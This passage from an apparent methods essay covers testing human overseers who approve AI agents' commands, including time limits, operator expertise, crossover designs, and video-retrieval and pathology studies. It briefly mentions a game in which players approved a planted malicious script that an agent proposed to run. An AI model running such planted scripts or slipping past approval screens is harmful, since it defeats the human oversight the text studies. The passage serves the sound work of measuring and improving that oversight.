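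The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is somewhat stronger. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it completely. An expert who first estimated 20%, then saw an AI estimate of 40% and answered 30%, would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Some of the change in estimates may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart.

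The study also looked at cases in which the AI led an expert into an error. A certain kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that line can mislead treatment. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI (about 7%), an expert moved from the right side of the line to the wrong side, agreeing with the AI. Time pressure did not make such errors more common, as 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without. The average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4), but with only 19 cases on each side, that difference could easily be due to chance.

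The choice of score also affects whether the AI appears to help. The experts' average error fell when they had the AI's estimate, but the AI moved them to the right side of the 25% line 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which reliance rose under time pressure and another in which it fell. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation.

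One possible explanation is that people under pressure do whatever is quickest, which means copying the AI's answer if it is already on the screen, or keeping their own if they decided before the advice arrived. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure worked faster when they saw the advice before deciding than when they saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. But people also relied slightly more on wrong advice shown afterwards when they were under pressure, which doesn't fit the explanation well. According to the paper, this result probably depends on how much time people had in each phase. Researchers who show advice after a first decision should therefore report the time allowed for each step as well as the total.

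The clearest evidence that a time limit can reverse a result comes from a writing task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read conflicting documents about a civic decision and wrote an essay justifying their choice. Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes. Under each limit, some could use an AI chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

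Zhi and colleagues found that people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began on their own when given 10 minutes, but worse essays when given 30. The extra 20 minutes helped those who began on their own a lot, but brought little benefit to the others. If Zhi and colleagues had tested only one limit, they would have concluded that early access to AI helps or that it hurts, depending on the limit they chose. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so asking participants how they had done would not have revealed the reversal. The same reversal may not occur when people check an agent's work, which is a different task from writing an essay. Still, a researcher who has tested a review tool with only one time limit has little basis for claiming that it helps at others.

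### Choosing a limit

If researchers know what job people will use the tool for, they should base the time limit on that job. A lead developer who has an hour a day to review 20 changes written by agents has an average of three minutes for each, so a test that allows 15 minutes per change would probably overstate how many faults the developer catches at work. But if the developer normally spends 20 seconds on some changes and ten minutes on others, a one-hour limit for all 20 changes will reproduce the job better than a three-minute limit for each.

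The source of the time pressure also matters. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because a countdown is running. Researchers can imitate this by giving operators a realistic queue of work and letting them see how much is left.

When a tool has many possible uses, researchers should test several time limits and assign operators or tasks to them at random. Running one long session and using its results at earlier points to estimate performance under shorter limits takes less testing, but it can mislead, because people who know they have seven minutes may spend the first two differently from people who have only two. A pilot helps find limits at which some operators succeed and others fail. Zhi and colleagues ran four pilots with 340 people in total before settling on their design.

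Researchers should then publish the share of faults caught and the rate of false alarms at every time limit, so that a company can look up the result for the time its developers have for a review, whether that is two minutes or ten.

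## Choosing novice and expert operators

A company can rely on published figures like these only if its own developers resemble the people who took the test. In *Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval*, Sauter, Gasser and colleagues (2024) explain that search contests typically evaluate a "tandem" of a human operator and the system they use. A different operator can therefore change the result as much as different software can.

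### Three kinds of expertise

Researchers who call someone an expert may mean that the person has practised with this particular tool, is skilled at this kind of task, or knows the subject. People often have one of these kinds of expertise without the others. For example, a designer who has used a coding agent every day for a year knows where it shows its recent history, but may not know what a shell command does. A database administrator may understand every command but never have had to judge someone else's in five seconds.

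Studies use the labels "novice" and "expert" inconsistently. In the Video Browser Showdown, the experts are the people who built the tools. Scott (2013), in *Adapting Content Based Video Retrieval Systems to Accommodate the Novice User*, defines an expert as someone with technical expertise in information retrieval, particularly with large video search systems. He recruited experts from his own research group, but none who had directly influenced the design of the tool they tested. His experts were skilled at the task but had no special practice with the tool. The novices in the 2013 Showdown were multimedia researchers and doctoral students, so some would probably have counted as experts in Scott's study. Halvey and Jose (2012), in *Bridging the gap between expert and novice users for video search*, thought the importance of expertise in video search was poorly understood, which is not surprising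 when the labels are this loose.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An hour of training or a better layout may help operators who approve a dangerous command because they overlooked the history log, but neither will do much for operators who read the log and didn't understand it.

### The two sessions of the Video Browser Showdown

The Showdown runs an expert session, in which developers operate their own systems, and then a novice session, in which people who have never seen those systems operate them. Willis and colleagues describe using both sessions as a way to assess search performance and usability.

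The expert session estimates the best performance anyone is likely to achieve with the tool, since a developer of the tool knows which features work and which to avoid. The estimate is rough, because a good programmer may be a mediocre searcher, and someone who used the tool every day for a year might do better. The novice session estimates how well the tool works on first use.

It is tempting to treat the gap between the two scores as a measure of usability. But the sessions differ in several other ways, as the report on the 2025 contest by Rossetto and colleagues makes clear:

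| | Expert session | Novice session |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Developers of the tools | People new to the tools |
| Tasks | Ad-hoc search, visual and conversational known-item search, question answering | Ad-hoc search, visual and textual known-item search |
| Collections | General, underwater and surgical videos | General videos only |

If a tool scores 90 with its developers and 60 with novices, some of the 30-point gap may be due to a confusing interface, and some to the developers' general skill at video search, which they would have with any tool. Differences in the tasks could also widen or narrow the gap. For example, the novices didn't have to search the underwater and surgical videos, which probably made their session easier. Giving both groups the same tasks, or testing the same people before and after they practised with the tool, would be a cleaner measure.

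Novices also vary a great deal in performance. Rossetto and colleagues charted how long participants took to submit their first answer, but left out the novices "due to the high variability in novice performance". That was reasonable, since they wanted a rough indication of how efficiently the systems processed queries. But for a company about to give a tool to new staff, the variation is one of the most important results. An average would not show, for example, that half of the new users find a clip in 30 seconds and the other half never find it.

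The results of one tool, vitrivr, show how unstable novice scores can be. According to *Competitive Video Retrieval with vitrivr at the Video Browser Showdown 2018* (2018), it scored 79 out of 100 in the experts' visual known-item searches and 0 in the novices'. A year later, Rossetto and colleagues reported 100 in both. The developers had a year to improve the tool, but the tasks, the rival teams and presumably the novices had changed too. Scores for each task type also seem to be relative to the best team's, because vitrivr came first in three types in 2019 and got exactly 100 in each. With only a few novices per tool, luck could account for much of such a swing.

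The way the organisers combined scores adds to this problem. In 2025 they counted only the best expert and the best novice from each team, so a tool that one novice used very well and another could not use at all would get full credit for the first novice's performance.

Some developers now build separate tools for beginners. In *VidBasys*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues describe a tool for a contest called Interactive Video Retrieval for Beginners. They simplified a system from the 2024 Showdown, for instance by showing one still image instead of three. They expect these changes to help beginners but report no test of them. If experts and beginners use different versions, the difference between their scores is an even weaker measure of the effect of practice.

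### A claim that novices matched experts

*Evaluating Novice and Expert users on Handheld Video Retrieval Systems* (Scott, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2013) concluded that a carefully designed interface "can equalise the performance of both novice and expert users". If that were generally true, companies could do much less training, but the experiment shows how hard such a claim is to establish.

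A team at Dublin City University built a video search tool for the iPad. Users could type a query, choose from 33 visual concepts such as "beach" or "crowd", or ask for images similar to one they had found. Six experts from the university's research group took part, along with 12 novices from a business school in Oslo who had never used an iPad or an advanced video search tool. Each person searched for 12 videos from written descriptions, with five minutes for each. The organisers of the wider evaluation later removed two of the 24 tasks.

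Both groups averaged just under three minutes per task, with each failure counted as five minutes. The experts as a group failed to find nine of the 22 videos, and the novices failed to find eight.

These are not the results of typical users, because the team used only the fastest time that anyone in a group achieved on each task. There were also twice as many novices. If the tasks were spread evenly, about six novices and three experts attempted each one. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of finding a video, each novice has a 40% chance, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one person succeeds is then

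three experts: 1 − 0.4³ = 94%
six novices: 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95%

The groups would look equal even though each expert was 50% more likely to succeed than each novice. Scott's thesis instead reports eight people in each group for the same experiment. About four people from each group would then have attempted each task, and the same calculation gives 97% for the experts and 87% for the novices. Taking the best result would still make the difference look half as large as it is.

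The tasks also left little room for a difference to appear. Scott classes ten of the 22 tasks as hard, mostly because the videos had little or no descriptive text attached. Both groups completed all 12 easy tasks. Of the hard ones, the novices completed two and the experts one. The eight or nine failures, at five minutes each, made up roughly two thirds of each group's total time, so the average mostly reflected tasks that nobody in the group could do. In the original report of the experiment, *TRECVid 2010 Experiments at Dublin City University*, Foley, Guo and colleagues (2010) had already suggested that the lack of medium-difficulty tasks might explain the identical times. The 2013 paper repeats this caveat, but its abstract leaves it out.

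The team's own findings do not support the idea that the groups were equal. In its presentation slides, DCU (2010) reports that a later analysis of more of the data showed the experts to be faster overall, although novices did better on the average position of the right video in the list of results.

Finally, Scott compared how many searches people made per task. Novices averaged 4.70 and experts 4.68. He reports a test with p = 0.21, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and concludes that the two groups performed similarly. But the number of searches is a poor measure of success, because people can make five good searches or five useless ones. He also appears to have used the wrong test, since the p-value matches an F-test, which checks whether the two sets of figures are equally spread out rather than whether their averages differ.

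Even the right test could not have shown that the groups were equal. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and in a small study they are usually compatible with a large one too. Suppose people's average times typically vary by 40 seconds (the standard deviation), and two groups of eight turn out to have exactly the same average. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference is

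0 ± 2.14 × 40 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0 ± 43 seconds

The experts could therefore be 43 seconds faster per task, about a quarter of three minutes. With six experts and 12 novices, the interval is almost the same, so it hardly matters which account of the group sizes is right.

Researchers who want to show that two groups are equal have to decide beforehand on a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then check whether the confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies entirely within that margin. If the margin is 15 seconds and the groups really are equal, researchers need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing it.

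The iPad study gives some reason to think beginners could use the tool productively. The novices gave it a median score of 6 out of 7 for ease of use, and as a group they found every easy video. It is unclear whether they would match experts on tasks of medium difficulty. They might not, since almost half of their searches used text alone, while the experts made more use of the visual features.

### Screening, training and practice

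Researchers can avoid many of these problems by preparing operators in a consistent way.

Screening should measure the three kinds of expertise separately. For a test of approval prompts, researchers could ask people how many hours they have used the agent and how often they review other people's commands, and have them explain ten commands that won't appear in the main test. Researchers should also publish how many people they turned away. If they keep only the one applicant in five who explains all ten commands correctly, the results will not apply to the other four.

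Everyone in the same group should then get the same training, preferably from written instructions or a video. If each tool's developers train their own novices in person, the test partly measures how well the developers teach. The training also has to treat faults consistently, because people who have just seen examples of malicious scripts will look for more of them.

A fixed amount of training still leaves some people better prepared than others. Scott gave his users 30 minutes with the iPad and access to 30 practice tasks, and started the test when they said they were ready. People are not always good judges of their own readiness, so it is safer to let them practise until they reach a set standard. Eight correct decisions out of ten would be too lax, because someone who tosses a coin has about a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and a 43% chance of passing at least once in ten. Someone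 who approves everything would also pass whenever two or fewer of the ten commands were dangerous. A better standard uses more items and sets separate requirements for hits and false alarms.

When researchers train people to a standard, the test scores don't show how long people took to reach it. Researchers should report that time, along with the number of people who never reached the standard. If a third of the trainees give up on a difficult tool and researchers count only the rest, the tool will look much better than it is.

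Operators who are paid a fixed amount per prompt earn the most by approving everything quickly. Researchers can instead deduct money for errors, but the size of the deductions affects how cautious operators are. If the deduction for a miss is 50 times the deduction for a false alarm, an operator maximizes earnings by refusing any command with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the deductions are equal, the threshold is 50%.

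To predict what people will do at work, researchers should base the deductions for errors on the consequences that operators themselves would face, which can differ from the total harm. A developer who wrongly refuses a command loses time immediately, but if the developer approves a dangerous one, the company or its customers may bear most of the harm. Deductions based on the full harm are useful for finding out how well people can do when they have a strong reason to be careful.

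### How practice can change the winner

A single session can't show how people will perform after a month. Suppose tool A is a plain search box and tool B has a dozen filters that take time to learn. In this invented example, the time per task follows

T(n) = L + (T₁ − L) × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the session, T₁ is the time in the first session, and L is the time that people approach after long practice. Each session halves the remaining distance to L. Tool A starts at 100 seconds and approaches 80, while tool B starts at 150 and approaches 50.

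| Session | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 150 seconds |
| 2 | 90 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 3 | 85 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 4 | 82.5 seconds | 62.5 seconds |

Tool A is much faster on first use, but tool B is faster from the third session on. If people do the same number of tasks in each session, by the end of the sixth they have made up the time they first lost by using tool B. Tool B is therefore the better choice for someone who searches every week, but not for someone who will use it only twice.

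Testing only beginners can also lead developers to make tools simpler than practised users need. Scott's novices found the list of visual concepts daunting, and he decided to shorten it in later versions. He may have been right, since many of the concepts worked badly and nobody used nine of them, but a first-use test can't distinguish a useless feature from one that takes time to learn.

To plot a learning curve, researchers should use a new set of tasks in each session and rotate the sets, so that some people get a given set in the first session and others get it in the fourth. Otherwise an easier set at the end will look like learning. Because people who struggle are more likely to drop out, researchers should compare sessions only among those who completed all of them, and report separately how many dropped out.

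Practice may not always improve oversight. An operator who has approved a thousand harmless commands may read the next one less carefully than they did on their first day. Researchers should therefore plot hits and false alarms as well as speed, because a curve of speed alone could hide a growing number of misses.

### Who can stand in for an AI overseer

The best operators for a test are people who will do the job, but researchers often can't get enough of them.

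Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms, are the easiest to recruit. Researchers can get hundreds within days and randomly assign them to different screens, which makes small differences between the screens easier to detect. Crowd workers may be quite similar to the agent's real users if it books holidays or orders groceries, but if it administers databases, researchers can learn very little about professional administrators from crowd workers' hit rate. The screen that works better for crowd workers may not even be the better one for administrators, because a detailed log that confuses a beginner may be what an administrator needs.

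Paid developers know what the commands do, so they are a much better choice for testing a coding agent. But they usually don't know the particular project, didn't set the agent's task, and won't have to repair the damage if it deletes something. A test with them can show whether competent programmers recognise a dangerous command on a given screen. It is weaker evidence of how often they would do so in their own work, where they know more about the code but may also be more impatient to finish.

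A company's own employees can work on real projects with tools they already know, so they are the best source for estimating what happens inside that company. But their results don't show how safe the product is for the public, because employees of an AI company probably know more than most customers about how agents fail. They may also have heard about the experiment from a colleague, or worry that their manager will see their score.

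Trained specialists, such as security analysts who have practised with the tool for weeks, serve much the same purpose as the developers in the Showdown's expert session. If they catch 95% of the faults, the job is possible with that tool, though ordinary users may do far worse. Their failures are more informative, because if specialists with plenty of time and practice miss half of the faults, a company has little reason to expect its busy developers to do better. The company should then change the tool or stop relying on people to catch those faults.

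## Separating the tool's effect from the operator's skill

Before a company replaces a tool, it needs to know whether poor results come from the tool, weak operators, or unusually hard tasks. To tell these apart, researchers have to plan who uses which tool on which task and record what happens during each attempt.

### A threefold gap between searchers

In *User Variance and its Impact on Video Retrieval Benchmarking*, Wilkins, Troncy and colleagues describe an unusually large experiment on this problem, run as part of TRECVID 2008. They recruited 36 people, 12 each from research institutes in Dublin, Glasgow and Amsterdam, and built three interfaces to one search engine. One listed individual shots, another showed whole broadcasts in rows, and the third let people zoom in on the video around each result. Because the engine was the same, any difference between the interfaces had to come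 from how they presented the results.

Each person used all three interfaces and searched with each one for four topics, such as people walking up stairs. They had ten minutes per topic to save as many matching shots as they could. Most were experienced searchers but new to video search.

Wilkins and colleagues then compiled two sets of results for each interface, one with the best user's result on each topic and the other with the median result. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when people find many relevant shots.

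| Interface | Best user on each topic | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of shots | 0.0366 | 0.0123 | 3.0 |
| Rows of broadcasts | 0.0306 | 0.0077 | 4.0 |
| Zooming | 0.0366 | 0.0121 | 3.0 |

The best results were at least three times as good as the median, but results did not differ significantly between interfaces. Wilkins and colleagues concluded that the choice of users affected performance more than anything else. If they are right, a research group could triple its score by recruiting different people.

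The threefold gap is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. The 36 people did 432 searches across 24 topics and three interfaces, so six people searched for each topic on each interface. The "best" result is therefore the highest of six, and chance would put it above the median even if everyone were equally skilled. Similarly, if six people each roll a die, the highest roll averages about 5.6 and the median averages 3.5.

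Search scores are more uneven than dice, which widens the gap. Suppose that everyone is equally skilled and that luck alone spreads the scores in an exponential distribution, with many low scores and a few high ones. On average,

highest of six = mean × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 2.45 × mean
median of six = 0.78 × mean

The ratio is 3.1, so luck alone could produce a gap as large as the one on two of the three interfaces. The real scores may not follow this distribution, and some of the 36 people were probably better searchers than others. But we can't tell from the published ratio how much of the gap is skill and how much is luck. The significance test doesn't separate the two either. Wilkins and colleagues found that the best results were significantly better than the median ones, but the highest of six results can't be lower than the median on any topic.

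A better test would rank the users on six of their 12 topics and check whether the highest scorers stay near the top on the other six. Users who had ranked high through luck rather than skill would fall back towards the average.

The sites differed in at least one lasting way, with Dublin users saving more shots than average and Glasgow users saving fewer. The instructions let each person decide whether to save a doubtful shot, so the Dublin users may simply have been more willing to save them, not more skilled.

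The test could easily have missed a real difference between the three interfaces, because it used a strict threshold (0.01) and had only 24 topics. The median score with the rows of broadcasts was 37% lower than with the list of shots. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated their own performance at −1.5 with the broadcasts, 0.4 with the list and 1.4 with the zooming interface. These ratings may be biased, as the Glasgow users thought they had done well with the interface their own university had built. Still, people at all three sites thought they had done badly with the broadcasts.

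### What makes up a score

A simple model helps to show what an experiment can and cannot separate:

score = mean + tool + operator + task + operator-by-tool + error

In this invented example, one person uses one tool on one task and scores 63 points.

| Term | What it stands for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average over all people, tools and tasks | 60 |
| Tool | How much this tool raises or lowers people's scores in general | +5 |
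| Operator | How much better or worse this person is than others, whatever the tool | +15 |
| Task | How much easier or harder this task is than the average one | −20 |
| Operator-by-tool | How well this tool suits this person in particular | −6 |
| Error | Everything else, such as a lucky first query or a lapse of attention | +9 |

Researchers see only the 63 points. They can estimate the separate terms only by testing the same people with several tools and the same tools with several people. If one developer tests one tool, researchers can't tell how much of the score is due to the developer, however many tasks they use.

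Wilkins and colleagues suggest that research groups can draw sounder conclusions by having an expert, usually someone who built the tool, do all the searches. This avoids the erratic results of beginners, but if each tool has its own expert, the measured difference between two tools still includes any difference in skill between their experts.

A tool may suit some tasks better than others, and this often matters, but the model includes that variation in the error instead of estimating it separately. Researchers who want their results to hold for new tasks should therefore test many different tasks, even if a few would be enough to compare the operators.

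### Two groups or one

The two basic ways to compare tools A and B are to give each tool to a separate group of people and to use a crossover design, in which everyone uses both.

Suppose that skill varies between operators with a standard deviation of 20 points, that the operator-by-tool term has a standard deviation of 8, and that the error has one of 30. Each person does eight tasks with each tool they use, which divides the variance of the error by eight. The standard error of the difference between the tools, which is roughly how far the measured difference tends to be from the true one, is then

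two separate groups of 12: √(2 × (20² + 8² + 30²/8) / 12) = 9.8 points
crossover with 12 people: √(2 × (8² + 30²/8) / 12) = 5.4 points

The crossover design needs half as many people and is almost twice as precise. The skill term, 20², cancels because the researchers compare each person with themselves. If someone is 15 points better than average with any tool, both of their scores are 15 points higher, and the difference between the scores stays the same.

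Even so, neither experiment could reliably detect a true difference of 10 points. At the usual 5% threshold, the result would be significant about 16% of the time with two groups and about 39% of the time with the crossover. To raise that chance to 80%, the researchers would need about 92 people in each of the two groups, or about 30 people in the crossover.

Adding people reduces the standard error more than adding tasks. If the 12 people in the crossover do 16 tasks with each tool instead of eight, the standard error falls from 5.4 to 4.5 points. If the researchers recruit 12 more people instead, it falls to 3.8 points with the same total number of attempts. More tasks average out luck, but a tool may still happen to suit these 12 people.

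Testing each tool with a separate group makes it hard to tell the tool's effect from the users' skill, as a 2020 comparison of two video search tools illustrates. In *On the User-centric Comparative Remote Evaluation of Interactive Video Search Systems*, Rossetto, Gasser and colleagues had seven people in Prague use SOMHunter, which won the Video Browser Showdown in 2020, and eight people in Basel use vitrivr, which won in 2019. Both groups did the same 42 known-item searches at the same time. SOMHunter's users succeeded in 67% of their attempts and vitrivr's in 51%.

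Rossetto and colleagues report that the difference is highly significant (p < 0.0001), but they treated all 618 attempts as independent, although the attempts came from only 15 people. It is safer to count each person once. SOMHunter's users solved between 21 and 29 tasks each and vitrivr's between 18 and 27, and a t-test on these totals still gives a p-value of about 0.002. So a few good or bad searchers probably don't explain the gap between the groups.

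The difference in results could still come from the people in Prague and Basel rather than from the tools. Each group used only its own university's tool, and nobody assigned people to the tools at random. If the Prague group were better at video search in general, the results would look the same. Recruiting more people from the same two universities would give a more precise estimate of the difference but wouldn't remove this doubt.

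Rossetto and colleagues also estimated how large such a comparison has to be. They used bootstrapping, drawing tasks and people at random from their results thousands of times and counting how often SOMHunter came out ahead. With two people per tool and 20 tasks, which is close to the size of a real contest, SOMHunter won 89% of the draws, but the difference was significant in only 31%. To get the same winner at least 95% of the time, they needed four to six people with 20 to 25 tasks, or two people with about 40. These figures apply to tools that differ as much as these two did, and more similar tools need larger tests.

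### Order and carry-over

People usually do better in the second half of a session because they have had practice, or worse because they are tired. If everyone in a crossover used tool A first, this change would look like an effect of tool B. Researchers avoid this by counterbalancing, which means that equal numbers of people use the tools in each order. They also need two sets of tasks, since nobody can search for the same clip twice without remembering where it was. With two tools and two sets of tasks, they need four groups:

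| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool A, set 1 | Tool B, set 2 |
| 2 | Tool A, set 2 | Tool B, set 1 |
| 3 | Tool B, set 1 | Tool A, set 2 |
| 4 | Tool B, set 2 | Tool A, set 1 |

People now use each tool first as often as second, and equally often with each set of tasks, so fatigue in the second half or an easier set affects both tools alike. The same plan works for comparing two ways of showing an agent's trace.

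For three or more tools, researchers often use a Latin square, a grid in which every tool appears once in each row and once in each column. Wilkins and colleagues used Latin squares to assign their interfaces and topics. For three tools, the square could look like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

This design balances each tool's position with only three groups, but not which tool comes before it. People often use B right after A and never right after C. If A teaches them something useful, B gets most of the benefit. Using all six orders fixes this but requires more groups.

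Counterbalancing works only if practice with either tool helps people equally with the other. Researchers call it carry-over when using one tool changes how people use the other. Suppose new users catch 60% of dangerous commands with tool A and 70% with tool B, because B highlights where each script came from. People who start with B learn to check this and later catch 70% with A as well, while people who start with A learn nothing that helps them with B. The average is then 65% for A and 70% for B, so the crossover measures a difference of 5 points, half the true difference of 10.

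Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing only the first halves, when nobody has used the other tool yet. In the example, that would show the full 10 points. But comparing two separate groups is imprecise, so this check will often miss a carry-over effect large enough to matter. It is better to reduce carry-over by letting people practise with both tools before the test or leaving a few days between the halves.

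Neither remedy works if the test depends on surprise, because people who have found one planted command will look for others. Separate groups are then better, even though they require many more people.

### A common baseline at nine sites

Crossovers are harder to arrange when every laboratory has its own tool and its own volunteers. *Comparing Interactive Information Retrieval Systems Across Sites* (Lagergren and Over, 1998) describes a solution from TREC-6, the 1997 round of the Text REtrieval Conference. Nine sites tested 12 search systems on the same six topics and 210,158 *Financial Times* articles. Each site also had its own searchers use a common baseline, a search system called ZPRISE.

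The sites could then compare how much each new system improved on the baseline, instead of comparing the raw scores:

difference = (system X − baseline at site 1) − (system Y − baseline at site 2)

If the searchers at site 1 score 15 points higher with any system, they raise the scores of both system X and the baseline by 15, so the difference between the two scores doesn't change.

NIST's *Proceedings* (1997) describe searchers at Oregon Health Sciences University who used a Boolean system, in which people combine search terms with words like AND and OR. Overall, they found a below-average share of the different answers to each question. That result alone could not show whether the system or the searchers were at fault. But the same people did better than average with the baseline, so the Boolean system was the more likely cause.

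A baseline removes the searchers' general skill but not the operator-by-tool term. If people at a site already know their own system and have never seen the baseline, their system will look better than it is. A comparison between two sites is also imprecise, because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. NIST's *TREC-6* slides give a minimum of four searchers per site, and with six topics, each searcher could do three searches per system. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, the standard error would be 13.5 points for the difference between a system and the baseline at one site, and 19 points for the comparison between two sites.

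According to NIST, the topics had the largest effect on the scores. An overall test showed that the 12 systems were not all equal, but no single pair differed significantly. Both results can hold because researchers have to set a stricter threshold when they compare individual pairs. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, and at the usual threshold about three of them would appear to differ by chance alone. Rutgers University, one of the nine sites, compared two systems in its own experiment. They scored 0.53 and 0.46, but with only four people using each, the difference was not significant.

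The TREC-6 results on operators also differ from those of Wilkins and colleagues. A searcher effect was absent almost as often as it was present. With so few searchers at each site, the experiment may have missed real differences between them. Even so, this result and the problem of picking the best of six together give good reason not to assume that operators always matter more than tools.

The common baseline did not last. NIST's *TREC-7 Interactive Track Guidelines* let each site choose its own control system and asked for at least eight searchers. A later NIST slide, *Interactive Track*, gives a minimum of 12 and adds a random order of topics. These changes improved comparisons within each site but made it impossible to compare systems across sites. Hersh and Over explain in *The TREC-9 Interactive Track Report* that, by the ninth conference, the organisers had designed the experiment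 only for comparisons within sites. Wilkins and colleagues still considered a shared baseline the ideal solution for video search, but thought it would take too much work to happen soon.

AI companies that test approval screens on their own staff could all include the same plain screen as a baseline and use the same set of prompts. Outsiders could then see whether a company's high hit rate comes from its screen or from unusually knowledgeable employees.

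### Finding where an attempt failed

Designs like these show how much a tool changes the score, but not why. For that, researchers need logs of what the tool displayed and what the operator did. In a search, the operator succeeds only if three things happen:

chance of success = chance that the tool displays the target × chance that the operator notices it once displayed × chance that the operator then submits it correctly

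Two tools with almost the same success rate can have very different weaknesses, as in this invented example:

| | Displayed | Noticed | Submitted correctly | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| Tool B | 70% | 92% | 95% | 61% |

Even a perfect search engine would raise Tool A's success rate only to 67%, while a layout that helped people notice 90% of the targets would raise it to 77%. Tool B has the opposite problem. Its users rarely overlook a target they are shown, but they often aren't shown it.

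Rossetto and colleagues describe a case from the 2019 Video Browser Showdown in which the search tool vitrivr found a clip but both of its users overlooked it. The score was the same as if the search engine had failed completely.

A tool's design can cause operators to overlook a target. In the same contest, novices using the VIRET tool brought the target onto the first page of results in four tasks but overlooked it in two of them. In their analysis of the contest, Rossetto and colleagues suspect that the page was too crowded, since it showed 88 or 140 images at once. To test this, researchers could randomly assign operators to view the same results with either 20 or 140 images per page.

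The first factor depends on the operator as well as the tool, because the operator writes the queries. In the comparison of SOMHunter and vitrivr, the target usually reached a higher position in SOMHunter's results. This may be because SOMHunter had the better search engine, or because its users rewrote their queries more often. Vitrivr's users spent more time looking through each list, which may have helped them overlook fewer targets. Rossetto and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because some of the logs were missing.

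Researchers should also log which items were visible on the screen and for how long. A target's position in the search engine's list doesn't prove that the target was on the screen, because the interface may rearrange the results or the operator may not scroll far enough. Researchers would also need an eye tracker to know where the operator was looking.

In the 2019 contest, teams logged the same actions in different ways, their computers' clocks were out of sync, and some tools lost their logs when they crashed. According to the analysis of that contest, any attempt to use the logs to compare the tools' efficiency objectively "would be futile". The organisers planned to record the lists of results as well, starting in 2020. After their own comparison, Rossetto and colleagues recommended a trial run in which every team must show that its logs are complete and consistent.

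The same three steps apply to approval prompts. The screen has to show the evidence of danger, and the operator has to notice and understand it, then refuse the command. Most players of the scalex.dev game approved "npm run analyze" when the malicious script was already on the screen. Logging how long each player had the script in view, then asking them what it did, would help show whether they overlooked or misunderstood it.

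### Whether the 2022 ranking held

Schall and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check a contest result, comparing vibro, CVHunter and Visione on 57 tasks. The three tools had finished close together in the 2022 Video Browser Showdown, which included only ten visual known-item searches. Each of the 12 people in the new comparison used only one tool.

To separate the effect of the search engines from the skill of the people using them, the researchers also had everyone start with the same written query, whose text they could not change for the first 45 seconds. Differences in the first list of results therefore came almost entirely from the tools. Schall and colleagues scored each list by the position of the right video, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. They scored later queries the same way on hard tasks, meaning those that none of a tool's users had solved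 with the first query alone.

| Tool | Shared first query, all tasks | Users' own text queries, hard tasks | Image queries, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| vibro | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.129 |
| CVHunter | 0.138 | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| Visione | 0.183 | 0.024 | 0.056 |

Visione had the best text search by a wide margin. Vibro had the worst, but did much better when people picked an image on the screen and asked for similar ones. The figures for hard tasks are harder to compare across tools than those for the first query, because each tool had its own set of hard tasks and the users chose the images. One person on the vibro team relied on image queries far more than most, so part of vibro's advantage may come from that person's skill.

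The ranking was the same under the contest's rule, which counts only each team's fastest correct answer, with vibro first, CVHunter second and Visione third. Vibro and CVHunter both did significantly better than Visione (p = 0.006 and p = 0.049), but the difference between the two was not significant. The rule about the first query may have helped vibro because it made people browse, which is vibro's strength.

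The ranking did not hold for individual users, whose average scores did not differ significantly between the tools. Scores varied far more among people who used the same tool. In the overall scores that Schall and colleagues list for each person, vibro's four users included both the lowest scorer of all 12 people, at 69.1, and the highest, at 93.5, whom the paper calls a "superuser".

The comparison of SOMHunter and vitrivr also shows that a team's score depends on more than its members' average skill. Rossetto and colleagues calculated what every possible pair of their 15 participants would have scored together, and the best pair had one user of each tool. One had solved 29 of the 42 tasks and the other 18, but between them they had solved 35, because the weaker searcher found clips that the stronger one had missed.

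Schall and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20 tasks to separate vibro from Visione reliably, and about 160 to separate vibro from CVHunter. They calculated this by drawing tasks at random while keeping the same four people on each team. A 160-task contest could therefore show that these four vibro users are faster as a team than these four CVHunter users. To find out which tool would be better for other people, researchers would have to recruit many more participants and either have each person use both tools or randomly assign each person to one.

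## Monitoring and approving actions as they happen

An operator who approves an agent's commands can catch more of the dangerous ones either by getting better at recognising danger or by refusing more often. Both raise the hit rate, so researchers who test approval prompts or live monitoring need a score that separates them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, provides one.

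### Sensitivity and response criterion

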